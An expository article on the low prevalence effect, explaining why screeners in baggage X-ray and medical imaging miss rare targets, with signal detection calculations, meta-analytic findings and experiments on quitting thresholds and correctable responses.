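# The low prevalence effect: why people miss rare failures, and how far expertise helps

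## What the low prevalence effect is and how it is measured

The low prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of the things one is looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists found it in research on visual search, the study of how people look for one thing among many. They call the thing being looked for the target, and target prevalence is the share of examined cases that contain one. The effect matters outside the laboratory because radiologists who read screening mammograms and officers who X-ray luggage look for targets that are rarely there.

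Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard Medical School, and two colleagues brought the effect to wide notice with an artificial version of baggage screening. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for tools in displays of 3 to 18 everyday objects, shown as semi-transparent grey photographs that overlapped on a noisy background. They could look for as long as they liked before deciding whether a tool was present. The experimenters varied the prevalence, which is the share of displays that contained a tool. Observers missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% prevalence, and 30% at 1% prevalence.

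At the lowest prevalence, twelve observers each searched 2,000 displays containing only about 20 tools in total. A 30% miss rate therefore means six missed tools per person, and with so few targets, chance alone could easily move one person's score by ten percentage points. The group averages are steadier, and other laboratories have found similar results. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports a similar tool search at Duke University with prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%. Under the usual rules, which did not let observers correct an answer, they missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a version with guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. Members of the public missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 among 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20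 among 1,000.

Answers in these tasks fall into four categories. If the case contains a target, the searcher either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If the case contains no target, the searcher either correctly says so or raises a false alarm. The hit and miss rates are percentages of the cases with a target, so they add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the percentage of cases without a target in which the searcher reports one.

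The low prevalence effect is an increase in the miss rate when the same targets appear less often, so a high miss rate alone does not demonstrate it. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, cites estimates that radiologists miss 20–30% of breast cancers in screening. Some of those cancers may be so hard to see that radiologists would miss them even if they were common. Measuring how much rarity contributes requires showing comparable cases to comparable readers at a higher prevalence and comparing the miss rates.

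### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Searchers may miss more targets because they have become worse at telling cases with a target from cases without one, or because they have become more reluctant to report a target on the same evidence. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical account of such decisions, distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that each case gives the searcher some evidence for a target. Cases with a target yield more evidence on average than cases without one, but the two ranges overlap, so the searcher needs a cut-off above which to answer "present". Raising the cut-off reduces both false alarms and hits.

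Two formulas turn a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F into separate measures of ability and reluctance:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average evidence in cases with a target and in cases without one. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A searcher with c = 0 favors neither answer, and one with a positive c needs more evidence before reporting a target.

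Ada and Ben are two invented screeners. Ada reports 84% of the bags that hold a weapon and 16% of the bags that do not. Her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and her c is −[1 + (−1)] / 2 = 0. Ben reports 50% of the bags with a weapon and 2.3% of those without. Since z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.023) = −2, his d′ is 0 − (−2) = 2 and his c is −[0 + (−2)] / 2 = 1. Ben misses half the weapons and Ada misses 16%, yet they are equally good at distinguishing bags with weapons from bags without. Ben could match Ada's miss rate by lowering his cut-off, but he would then raise about seven times as many false alarms.

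A low miss rate can also make a screener look better than she is. A third screener, Cleo, misses 16% of the weapons, as Ada does, but also stops half of the harmless bags, so her d′ is only 1. Ranking the three by misses alone would put Cleo level with Ada and well above Ben, even though she is worse than both at telling bags with weapons from harmless ones.

When prevalence falls, searchers' hit rate and false alarm rate generally both fall, and they answer more quickly on cases without a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, describes this pattern, as does Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. Cox connects the shorter searches with a lower quitting threshold, which is the amount of searching a person does before answering that no target is present.

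As a worked example, the table below uses the averages that Fleck and Mitroff published for their ten observers under the usual rules. The last three columns are calculated from those averages, and the final column is a variant of d′.

| Target prevalence | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | dₐ (slope 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 | 3.34 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 | 3.14 |
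| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 | 2.96 |

Going by d′, the observers' ability stayed the same while their miss rate tripled, and only their criterion changed. That result is suspiciously neat, and it rests on very little data. The ten observers together made only about seven, four and six false alarms in the three blocks, so a few more accidental key presses would have changed the d′ and criterion values.

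There is also a doubt about d′ itself. The formula assumes that the evidence is equally spread out in cases with and without a target. Weapons differ a good deal from one another, so cases with a target may well produce the more variable evidence. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, note that recent studies in which researchers changed the prevalence favour a different measure, dₐ, with a slope of 0.6. The slope s stands for the spread of the evidence without a target divided by the spread with one, and the general formula is

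dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

With a slope of 1, it reduces to d′. With a slope of 0.6, the same observers' discriminability falls by about a tenth from the 50% block to the 2% block (last column of the table). So whether we conclude that rarity only makes people stricter, or also makes them somewhat worse at the task, depends partly on an assumption about evidence that nobody observes directly. Measuring the rise in the miss rate requires no such assumption, so that rise is safer to compare across experiments.

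### Time on watch and the arithmetic of alarms

Researchers measure the low prevalence effect by comparing how well people detect the same targets at two prevalences. The difference can appear in people who have only just started, which distinguishes it from the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time on watch. Norman Mackworth made that decline a standard subject in the 1940s with experiments in which people watched a moving pointer for hours and had to notice an occasional double jump. It is measured by comparing the early part of a watch with the late part.

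The tasks also differ in how long the target stays visible. Mackworth's signals were brief, so an observer whose mind wandered for a second could miss one for good. In screening, as Wolfe points out, the expert examines a complex image that stays in view until he or she chooses to move on. A lapse of attention takes up some time, but the expert can still find the tumour afterwards.

In the late 1960s, W. P. Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley studied the probability of a signal in vigilance tasks, including its probability during practice beforehand. Wolfe cites their work as a reason to expect that people will also find rare items less often in screening. A tired screener may miss rare items both because of time on watch and because the items are rare. Fleck and Mitroff separated these two causes by varying the order of the blocks in a session of about 80 minutes. Half of their observers started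 with the 50% prevalence block and finished with the 2% block, and the other half did the reverse. If time on watch had caused the misses, observers who searched for the rare targets first should have missed fewer of them, but the order made no systematic difference.

When targets are very rare, most alarms are false even if the searcher is good, because there are so many harmless cases that could set one off. Suppose Ada moves from a pile with many weapons to a pile with few, and her hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same. A smaller share of her alarms will now be correct. This is arithmetic, and it would also hold for a machine with fixed error rates. It is separate from the low prevalence effect, which is a change in the searcher's own hit rate. The effect partly offsets the fall in the share of correct alarms, because a searcher who becomes stricter raises fewer false alarms.

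### Rare targets and ultra-rare ones

A prevalence of 1%, the lowest in the original experiment, is still high by the standards of medical screening. Wolfe gives three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America, a prevalence of 0.3–0.4%. Other published figures are slightly higher, at about 0.5%, presumably because they cover different groups of women and examinations. At Wolfe's rate, a radiologist who read 5,000 screening mammograms in a year would encounter 15 to 20 cancers.

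Cancer also has several signs, such as a lump or a distortion in the pattern of the tissue, each with its own prevalence. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, point out that architectural distortions, one marker of possible cancer, appear in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. The same radiologist would see at most two or three of them a year.

Prevalence can mean the share of cases with any target at all or the share with one particular kind of target. Evidence from Wolfe and colleagues suggests that people miss more targets of a rare kind even when other kinds are common. When they mixed common and rare kinds of target in one session, observers missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of a less common kind and 52% of the rarest.

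Mitroff and Biggs were able to study much rarer targets than would be practical in a laboratory by using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. Players inspect simulated X-ray images of carry-on bags for forbidden objects, from water bottles and scissors to guns and dynamite. The game's developer, Kedlin, gave the researchers anonymous records of play. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 kinds of illegal item each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Players found these ultra-rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags.

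Between those extremes, detection rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency, which accounted for about 92% of the variation in how often players found an item (adjusted R² = .92). On such a line, each doubling of frequency raises detection by the same amount, whether from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 1% to 2%. Wolfe's much smaller data set has a similar shape. The miss rate rose at a rate of roughly 13 or 14 percentage points per tenfold fall in prevalence, both from 50% to 10% and from 10% to 1%. Three points do not establish a curve, but the agreement suggests that the miss rate may keep rising as targets become rarer.

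Half of the bags in the game held something illegal. Stephen Mitroff, the Duke psychologist who led the work, said the result therefore could not be due to overall vigilance or how often players responded, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A player who reported an object in every second bag could not fall into the habit of answering "nothing here". Players seem to have learned which objects were worth looking for.

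The game data have weaknesses. In Wolfe's main experiment the same set of tools was common in one block and rare in another. In the game some kinds of object were rare and others common, and an object that seldom appears may also be small, oddly shaped or easy to mistake for something harmless. Players may also not have known some of the rarest items well enough to recognise them, which would be a failure of knowledge more than of search. A correlation across item types cannot rule out these explanations without further checks. The players were also anonymous people with a phone and nothing at stake. Public accounts of the data set's size differ: Mitroff and Biggs write of "millions of trials", Smithsonian Magazine of 20 million data points and the Association for Psychological Science of about 200 million trials. Any of these is ample, and Mitroff said that his group had since replicated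 the effect several times in a larger set of about 1.5 billion. A larger sample makes the curve more precise without making the players more like radiologists. Mitroff was cautious about applying the result to real work, at least as Medical Xpress (2013) quotes him, saying that the situation in the game "may be what occurs in many real-world searches."

Everyone in these experiments was an amateur, because an experiment at 1% prevalence needs thousands of cases, and Wolfe notes that a radiologist reads that many over a year rather than an afternoon. The amateurs also worked fast. Fleck and Mitroff's observers took less than three seconds per display on average, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Professionals might do better, since they know what the rare signs look like and understand how serious a miss would be. But if people learn from experience how seldom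 a target appears, and search accordingly, expertise may not protect them, because a professional who has looked at clean cases for twenty years has had the most of that experience. The same doubt applies to specialists who now check the output of AI systems for occasional dangerous failures, although the evidence comes almost entirely from images.

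## How rarity raises the threshold for reporting a target

A searcher who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. If only one bag in a hundred holds a gun, an ambiguous dark shape on the X-ray is probably something harmless, such as a hair dryer. So part of the low prevalence effect may be good judgement. One way to find out is to calculate how strict an ideal searcher would be and measure how far real people depart from that.

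### The best criterion for a given prevalence

Signal detection theory gives an exact answer if we know the prevalence p, the searcher's discriminability d′ and how bad each kind of error is, counting correct answers as zero. We set the zero of the evidence scale midway between the averages for cases with and without a target, which are then d′/2 and −d′/2. Because d′ assumes that both kinds of case have the same spread, evidence x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a case with a target as from one without. For Ada, the invented screener with a d′ of 2, evidence of x = 1 is about 7.4 times as likely to come from a bag with a weapon as from a harmless one.

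Ada has to weigh that ratio against the rarity of weapons. Before she looks, the odds that a bag holds a weapon are p to 1 − p. After she looks, Bayes' rule makes them

[p / (1 − p)] × e^(d′x)

She should report a weapon when these odds are higher than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for x gives the best criterion, c*:

c* = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

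Here is what the formula implies for Ada:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | c* | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 50% | 99 | −2.30 | 0.05% | 90% |

Missing 90% of the weapons minimises Ada's total errors. Among 10,000 bags with 100 weapons, she would miss about 90 and raise about five false alarms, for a total of about 95 errors. If she kept her criterion at 0, she would miss only 16 weapons but stop about 1,570 harmless bags. Someone who always answered "no weapon" would make exactly 100 errors, so if misses and false alarms count equally, Ada's searching prevents only about five errors.

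At a checkpoint, missing a gun is worse than searching a bag unnecessarily. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that weighting cancels the 99-to-1 odds against a weapon, and Ada's best criterion returns to 0. Her errors over the 10,000 bags would then be as bad as about 3,100 false alarms, compared with about 8,900 under the strict criterion of 2.30. In breast screening, where three or four women per 1,000 have cancer, a miss would have to be roughly 250 to 330 times as bad as a false alarm for a neutral criterion to be best.

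The criterion also falls as discriminability rises, because the formula divides by d′. At 1% prevalence, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, a screener with a d′ of 4 would need a criterion of only 1.15 and would miss about 20% of the weapons instead of 90%.

### Is the shift an error?

One view is that people in these experiments behave sensibly. Their only stake is getting answers right, so they treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and being stricter about reporting rare targets reduces their total errors. On this view, the incentives are at fault, and people would be less strict if misses had worse consequences. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) provide some support in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, where they found that reward diminishes the low prevalence effect when people look for several targets of different prevalence.

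The other view is that people cannot help becoming stricter when targets have been rare, however bad a miss would be. A rise in the miss rate is not enough to decide between these views, because the ideal searcher's miss rate rises too. The difference between the best criteria at two prevalences does not depend on how bad misses and false alarms are, provided this is the same at both. If misses are 99 times as bad as false alarms, Ada should still move her criterion from −2.30 at 50% prevalence to 0 at 1%, which raises her miss rate from 0.05% to 16%. The low prevalence effect is therefore not in itself a sign of bad judgement, although people may move their criterion by the wrong amount or end up at the wrong one.

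We can check how far people shift their criterion without knowing how much they mind each kind of error, because that cancels out. Fleck and Mitroff's observers provide one comparison, and *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011) provides another. In that study, 15 novices looked for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of bags with 18 objects each, in blocks of 300 bags at 6%, 50% and 94% prevalence. They missed 15%, 6% and 2% of the weapons, respectively. Their d′ was 3.6 at both extremes, while their criterion fell from 0.6 at 6% prevalence to −0.3 at 94%.

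The table compares these shifts with the ones the formula recommends. The last column is for a different rule, explained below.

| Observers | Change in prevalence | Observed shift in c | Shift that minimises errors | Shift that equalises misses and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and Mitroff | 50% to 10% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fleck and Mitroff | 50% to 2% | 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.86 |
| Ishibashi and colleagues | 94% to 6% | 0.90 | 1.53 | 1.25 |

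People moved their thresholds in the right direction, but only about 60–75% of the way. These figures are rough because they come from group averages and, for Fleck and Mitroff, from very few false alarms. Still, they show no sign that people overreact to rarity. Misjudging how rare the weapons were doesn't explain why Ishibashi's observers fell short, because their estimates when asked after each block averaged 7%, 55% and 92%, very close to the true rates.

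People may be trying to make about as many misses as false alarms, rather than to minimise errors. Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012) call this an "equalizing strategy" in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*. It gives a neutral criterion at 50% prevalence and a strict one when targets are rare, because a few misses are then already a large share of the targets. At 1% prevalence, Ada would have a criterion of about 1.46 and a miss rate of 68%. As the table shows, this rule comes closer to the observed shifts than the error-minimising one does. But Fleck and Mitroff's observers made about ten misses for every false alarm at both 10% and 2% prevalence, so they were not equalising the two.

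It is harder to judge where people set their threshold for reporting a target, because the criterion (c) measured in a search task also depends on when they stop searching. A searcher who stops before her eyes reach the tool answers "absent", and the formula for c counts that miss as reluctance to report. At 50% prevalence, Fleck and Mitroff's observers already had a criterion of 0.59, where equal costs call for 0. If that figure reflected only how much evidence they demanded, they acted as if a false alarm were about nine times as bad as a miss, which is backwards for any kind of screening. Stopping early could also produce a criterion this high.

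So the shift looks like a reasonable, if incomplete, adjustment to rarity. But a screening organisation needs a criterion that reflects how serious its own misses are, and people who simply try to avoid mistakes will not arrive at one.

### What 29 publications found together

Two small experiments cannot establish how general the shift is. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (July 2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence of 1–30% with a medium prevalence of 40–60%. The searches ranged from finding a letter T among Ls to reading medical images and baggage X-rays.

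They expressed each change as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence one, so a negative g for the criterion means that people were stricter when targets were rare. The pooled effect on the criterion was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is very large by the standards of psychology. Because g is measured in units of the variation among people, while c and c* are measured in units of the variation in the evidence, this result does not mean that c rose by 1.80, and it can't be compared directly with c*.

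Discriminability showed no reliable change (g = 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37). That fits the constant d′ in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, but the agreement is less decisive than it looks. Caruso and colleagues expect the result of a new study to fall between −0.66 and 0.92, which leaves room for real losses of discriminability in some tasks. They also used d′, so the doubt about its equal-spread assumption applies to all 62 comparisons, and a small loss could have gone undetected in many of them.

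The criterion moved further when the gap between the two prevalences was larger. Each additional percentage point was associated with an increase of about 0.054 in g, or roughly half a standard deviation for ten points. Caruso and colleagues describe the relation as approximately linear, but the formula for c* implies a nonlinear relation because it depends on the odds. A twenty-point drop in prevalence from 25% to 5% should raise the best criterion only about twice as much as a three-point drop from 5% to 2%.

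This difference matters for targets much rarer than those in the experiments. When prevalence falls from 2% to 0.02%, its distance from a 50% baseline grows by less than two percentage points, so a straight line would predict almost no further shift in the criterion. A calculation based on the odds implies that the best criterion should more than double. Most of the studies' low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%, too narrow a range to show which prediction is right. In the Airport Scanner data, however, detection kept falling with the logarithm of frequency, which suggests that a straight line predicts poorly for very rare targets.

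The true shift may well be smaller than the pooled estimate of 1.80. Smaller, less precise studies reported larger shifts than bigger ones, and the statistical test for that pattern was significant (p = .013). This pattern would appear if small studies with weak results went unpublished, and the analysis included only published, peer-reviewed work. Caruso and colleagues think that genuine differences between tasks are the likelier cause, though both could be true. The average also omits more than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects, because they were reported with too little information to use. Still, it is hard to believe that the true shift is zero, since even the range for new studies (−3.50 to −0.10) lies wholly below zero.

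An earlier meta-analysis of 37 effects from 13 publications, Horowitz's *Prevalence in visual search* (2017), had also concluded that prevalence shifts the criterion without changing discriminability. Horowitz also found smaller criterion shifts in simulated baggage searches and larger ones in searches for simple shapes. Caruso and colleagues could not confirm either difference, though they had too few shape studies for a fair test. They suspect that Horowitz treated several results from the same publication as independent, which makes chance differences look reliable. In the newer analysis, shifts were larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, and did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

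### Reluctance to answer, or a different reading of the evidence

A higher criterion can arise in two ways. A technician may see a blood cell just as she otherwise would but be less inclined to call it cancerous, or the cell may look healthier to her because she expects healthy cells. Signal detection theory cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Trueblood (2022) demonstrates this in *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making* by simulating data with one bias or the other and running the standard analysis, which showed a shift in the criterion in both cases.

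To separate them, Trueblood and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making*, used response times as well as answers. They relied on the diffusion decision model, in which a person gathers evidence over a second or so until the running total reaches one of two limits, here "blast" (a cancerous white blood cell, associated with acute leukaemia) or "non-blast". The model has three parts that matter here:

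- The start point is where the total stands before the image appears. If it is closer to "non-blast", the person has a response bias.
- The drift rate is the speed and direction in which the image moves the total. If every image moves it a little more towards "non-blast" than it should, the person has a stimulus evaluation bias.
- The distance between the limits reflects caution, or how much evidence the person wants before giving either answer.

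A head start toward one answer matters most for quick answers, since a long run of evidence can overcome it. A bias in the drift keeps adding up for as long as the person looks. Researchers can therefore tell which bias is present by comparing errors across fast and slow answers.

The researchers also needed a measure of how cancerous each cell looked. They took it from a neural network trained to classify images, which gave the odds that image i showed a blast. With the logarithm of those odds written as o, the drift rate for the image is

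d = u + v × o

where v is the weight the person gives to the image and u is the stimulus evaluation bias. Suppose v is 1 and u falls from 0 to −0.3 because blasts have become rare (the numbers are invented). A clear blast with o = 1 still drifts towards "blast", at 0.7 instead of 1. A borderline one with o = 0.2 now has a drift of −0.1, so the evidence itself leads towards the wrong answer.

In the first of three experiments, 39 students at Vanderbilt University classified cells at 25%, 50% and 75% prevalence. In the second, 57 other students began at 50%, after which one group continued at 10% and the other at 90%. The third tested 19 medical laboratory professionals at 50% and then at 90%. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the student data in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* and report that the students knew the share of blasts before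 each block and received no feedback during the main task.

At 10% prevalence the students missed 51.1% of the blasts. In the same experiment they classified about 68% of the cells correctly at 50% prevalence, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9 if they favoured neither answer. With a d′ that low, someone minimising errors at 10% prevalence would miss about 97% of the blasts. Here too, people raised their threshold far less than the formula recommends.

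Prevalence affected both the start point and the evaluation of the images, but the students mainly showed a response bias, while the professionals mainly showed a stimulus evaluation bias. If that difference holds up, a warning to be less cautious might help novices more than experts, because experts would need to see the borderline cells differently. This is an inference that nobody tested in these experiments.

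Trueblood and her colleagues offer further evidence for the difference. They tried to correct each person's answers by comparing them with that person's answers to similar-looking cells. The correction raised the students' accuracy by up to six percentage points, as expected if many of their errors were random. With the same neural-network measure of similarity, it raised the professionals' accuracy by one point at 90% prevalence and lowered it by several points at 50%. Trueblood takes this as a sign that experts err consistently, giving the same wrong answer to cells that look alike. But the professionals were already right about 90% of the time, so they had far fewer errors to correct.

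I would not rely heavily on the contrast between experts and novices, though the method is good. The study tested only 19 professionals, and never at low prevalence. Their bias appeared when blasts were common, so we can only guess whether the opposite bias appears when blasts are rare. Other work also makes the split between experts and novices look less clear. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, researchers pushed people to report targets more or less freely, and a bias in the drift described the change better than a bias in the start point. People may therefore not need expertise to change how they read the evidence.

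Response bias can occur even when there is no target to see. *Prevalence-based decisions undermine visual search* (2013) describes a difficult search in which people reported targets faster when targets were common. They showed a similar pattern of answers even in an experiment where no targets appeared, so those answers must have come from their expectations rather than the images.

### Telling people the odds

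If people become stricter about reporting targets because they expect few of them, telling them when a target is likely should make them less strict. Experimenters test this with probability cueing, in which a signal before each image indicates how likely it is to contain a target, but the results conflict.

In a second experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, 15 new observers saw a plus sign or an asterisk before each bag. In the block with 20% prevalence overall, one symbol meant a 50% chance of a weapon and the other a 6% chance, and both were always accurate. The observers learned the difference, estimating the chances at 46% and 13%, and they searched for longer before answering "absent" when the cue meant a 50% chance. Yet their miss rates depended on how common weapons were in the block as a whole, and hardly at all on the cue. In 2010, Lau and Huang had used coloured backgrounds as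 cues and also found that the miss rate followed the actual prevalence, even when the cues were always right.

An ideal searcher who knew that a bag had an even chance of holding a weapon would ignore the previous hundred bags. People's failure to do this is better evidence of a real error than the shift in their criterion. *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* suggests that people may form their own estimate of prevalence from direct experience, and that a cue cannot override this estimate. Experience also takes time to accumulate. In a 2010 experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert slowly lowered the prevalence from 100% to zero and raised it again over 1,000 trials. People's criteria followed with a delay, as if they were averaging over about four dozen trials.

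In other experiments, cues did change what people reported. Ishibashi and Kita (2014) found in *Probability Cueing Influences Miss Rate and Decision Criterion in Visual Searches* that cues affected misses, the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent". *Dissociation in decision bias mechanism between probabilistic information and previous decision* also reports a higher criterion after a low-probability cue, with no reliable change in d′.

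The earlier failures may be partly due to the small number of targets. In the 20% block, each of Ishibashi's observers saw at most 12 weapons after the 6% cue, so one extra miss changed that person's miss rate by at least eight percentage points. A moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Most plausibly, cues do shift the criterion, but by less than they should, and recent experience retains much of its influence.

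Experts also respond to cues. In an earlier study by Trueblood's group, *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, a cue that the next cell was likely to be a blast moved the start point slightly towards "blast" in both novices and pathologists, but left the drift rates largely unchanged. By contrast, professionals who worked through hundreds of cells at 90% prevalence began to read the images differently. Perhaps a cue changes which answer an expert is ready to give, while a long run of similar cases changes how the next one looks to her. No experiment has yet compared the two effects in the same experts.

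## How searches end too early, look in the wrong place or produce the wrong response

A searcher's threshold for reporting a target matters only once she is looking at the target. In a bag with 18 objects, she has to get that far first, and she can still go wrong afterwards. Rarity can cause a miss at four steps:

1. **Guidance.** Attention goes first to objects that share features with the expected target, such as the long, thin outline of a knife. If the searcher has rarely found knives, her attention may go to other shapes.
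2. **Judgement.** She decides whether the object she is looking at is a target. If targets are rare, she may take a real one for something harmless.
3. **Stopping.** If she has found nothing, she either looks at another object or gives up. After many empty bags, she may give up before she reaches the weapon.
4. **Response.** She presses a key for "present" or "absent". After a hundred "absent" answers, she may press that key out of habit.

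Small losses at several steps can add up to a large one. Suppose that when weapons are common, a screener looks at 95% of them before she ends her search, recognises 95% of those and presses the right key for 98% of the ones she recognises. She finds 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 88% of the weapons and misses 12%. If rarity lowers these rates to 85%, 85% and 95%, she misses 31%. Even if she never pressed the wrong key, she would still miss 28%. The rates for each step are invented, but the 12% and 31% miss rates are close to those in the early experiments.

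### One threshold for judging and another for stopping

Misjudging an object and stopping too soon both produce misses, so the miss rate alone doesn't show which one occurred. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) separated the two by also measuring how long people took to answer.

In their first experiment, 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. Observers raised more false alarms, the reverse of what happens when targets are rare. Their "present" answers were no faster than usual, but their "absent" answers, now the rare ones, became much slower. If people answered "absent" quickly at low prevalence only because they were used to giving that answer, they should have answered "present" quickly here.

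In the second experiment, prevalence changed gradually between 100% and zero. As targets became rarer, the criterion rose and people answered "absent" sooner, and both effects reversed as targets became more common. Neither d′ nor the time people took to answer "present" varied with prevalence.

Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes both the quitting threshold and the decision criterion. When targets become rare, a searcher needs more evidence to decide that an object is a target, and she gives up sooner.

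Neither change would be enough alone. If only the criterion rose, people would report fewer objects but would still have just as many to check, so they would have no reason to stop earlier. If only the quitting threshold fell, they would answer "absent" sooner, but their false alarms would fall too little. For example, a screener with a 1% chance of mistaking any harmless object for a weapon would raise a false alarm on 9.6% of harmless ten-object bags if she checked every object, and on 4.9% if she stopped after five. If she checked the objects in random order, stopping after five would also mean reaching only half the weapons, so her hits and false alarms would fall by about the same proportion.

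Real observers do not show that pattern. Among Fleck and Mitroff's observers who could not correct their answers, the hit rate fell by about a quarter when prevalence dropped from 50% to 2%, while the false alarm rate fell by more than 90%. The second figure is based on few false alarms, but the gap between the two falls is wide. A stricter judgement of each object would explain it.

People seem to set their quitting threshold partly by how long they usually take to find something. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, experimenters tracked people's eyes and secretly inserted targets mid-search. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds (about 25%) sooner than in a control experiment. They also looked at fewer objects than people whose targets appeared after four seconds.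 The experiment varied when targets appeared rather than how often, but searchers also look at fewer objects per display as prevalence falls, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

Incomplete search also contributes to misses in medicine. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24–36% of missed targets in mammography lay in areas the radiologist had not searched. Rarity may not be the reason, since radiologists might skip some of those areas even if cancers were common. The estimates also imply that radiologists had searched the right area in most of the cases they missed.

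The two-threshold account probably needs amending, because it assumes that a searcher who stops without finding a target always answers "absent". At high prevalence, people sometimes raise so many false alarms that they seem to be guessing "present" because targets have been common. *Prevalence-based decisions undermine visual search* also suggests such guessing, in an experiment that contained no targets. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* provides some weaker evidence. When people watched continuously instead of answering about one display at a time, the frequency of targets did not affect false alarms, perhaps because nobody had to give an answer when unsure. If people do guess, they will mostly guess "absent" when targets are rare, which adds to their misses.

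### Mistakes that people can take back

Fleck and Mitroff proposed a simpler explanation, that many misses happen because people notice the tool but answer "absent" too quickly to stop themselves. To test this, they let ten of their twenty observers reverse their previous answer by pressing the Escape key during the next display. Each display vanished as soon as the observer answered, and the next appeared half a second later. The observers got no feedback on their answers, so they could correct only the mistakes they noticed themselves.

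The counts below follow from the group averages and the number of tools that the ten observers saw.

| Target prevalence | Tools shown | Missed at first | Still missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 40 (4%) |
| 10% | 200 | 38 (19%) | 20 (10%) |
| 2% | 200 | 54 (27%) | 20 (10%) |

At 2% prevalence, the observers corrected almost two-thirds of their misses. Of all corrections made with the key, 94.4% were for missed tools. The observers without a correction key also seemed to notice some of their mistakes. Although they received no feedback, they spent 161 milliseconds longer on the display after a missed rare tool than on the one before it. They also responded an average of 231 milliseconds faster before a miss than before a hit.

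Fleck and Mitroff's experiment gives good evidence that letting people correct their answers made the low prevalence effect much smaller. The gap in miss rates between the 2% and 50% blocks shrank from 19 percentage points to 6. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can make corrections, but I think that goes too far. With corrections, observers still missed 10% of the tools at 2% prevalence and 4% at 50%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .226), but with ten observers the test could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

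A correction also does not prove that the observer pressed the wrong key by accident. She may have decided that there was no tool, then noticed one just too late to stop her response. In that case, she stopped searching too soon, even though she could still correct the answer.

This search was easy because the tools lay among separate objects on a white background. In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe let people correct their answers in a harder search, for guns and knives in realistic images of baggage. Many of the extra misses at low prevalence remained. A correction key doesn't help a searcher who never noticed the knife or mistook it for a pen.

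Anina Rich and colleagues had found a similar division in 2008, using simple shapes. When the target stood out and the search was easy, people seemed to miss rare targets because they gave the wrong response. When people had to examine the items more closely, they seemed to miss rare targets because they stopped searching too early. Making them wait before answering removed the prevalence effect in the easy search but not in the difficult one.

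Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, found that corrections reduced the effect without removing it when people searched for a letter T among Ls. The results do not really conflict, because hasty responses account for much of the effect when targets are easy to recognise and less of it when they are hard to find or identify.

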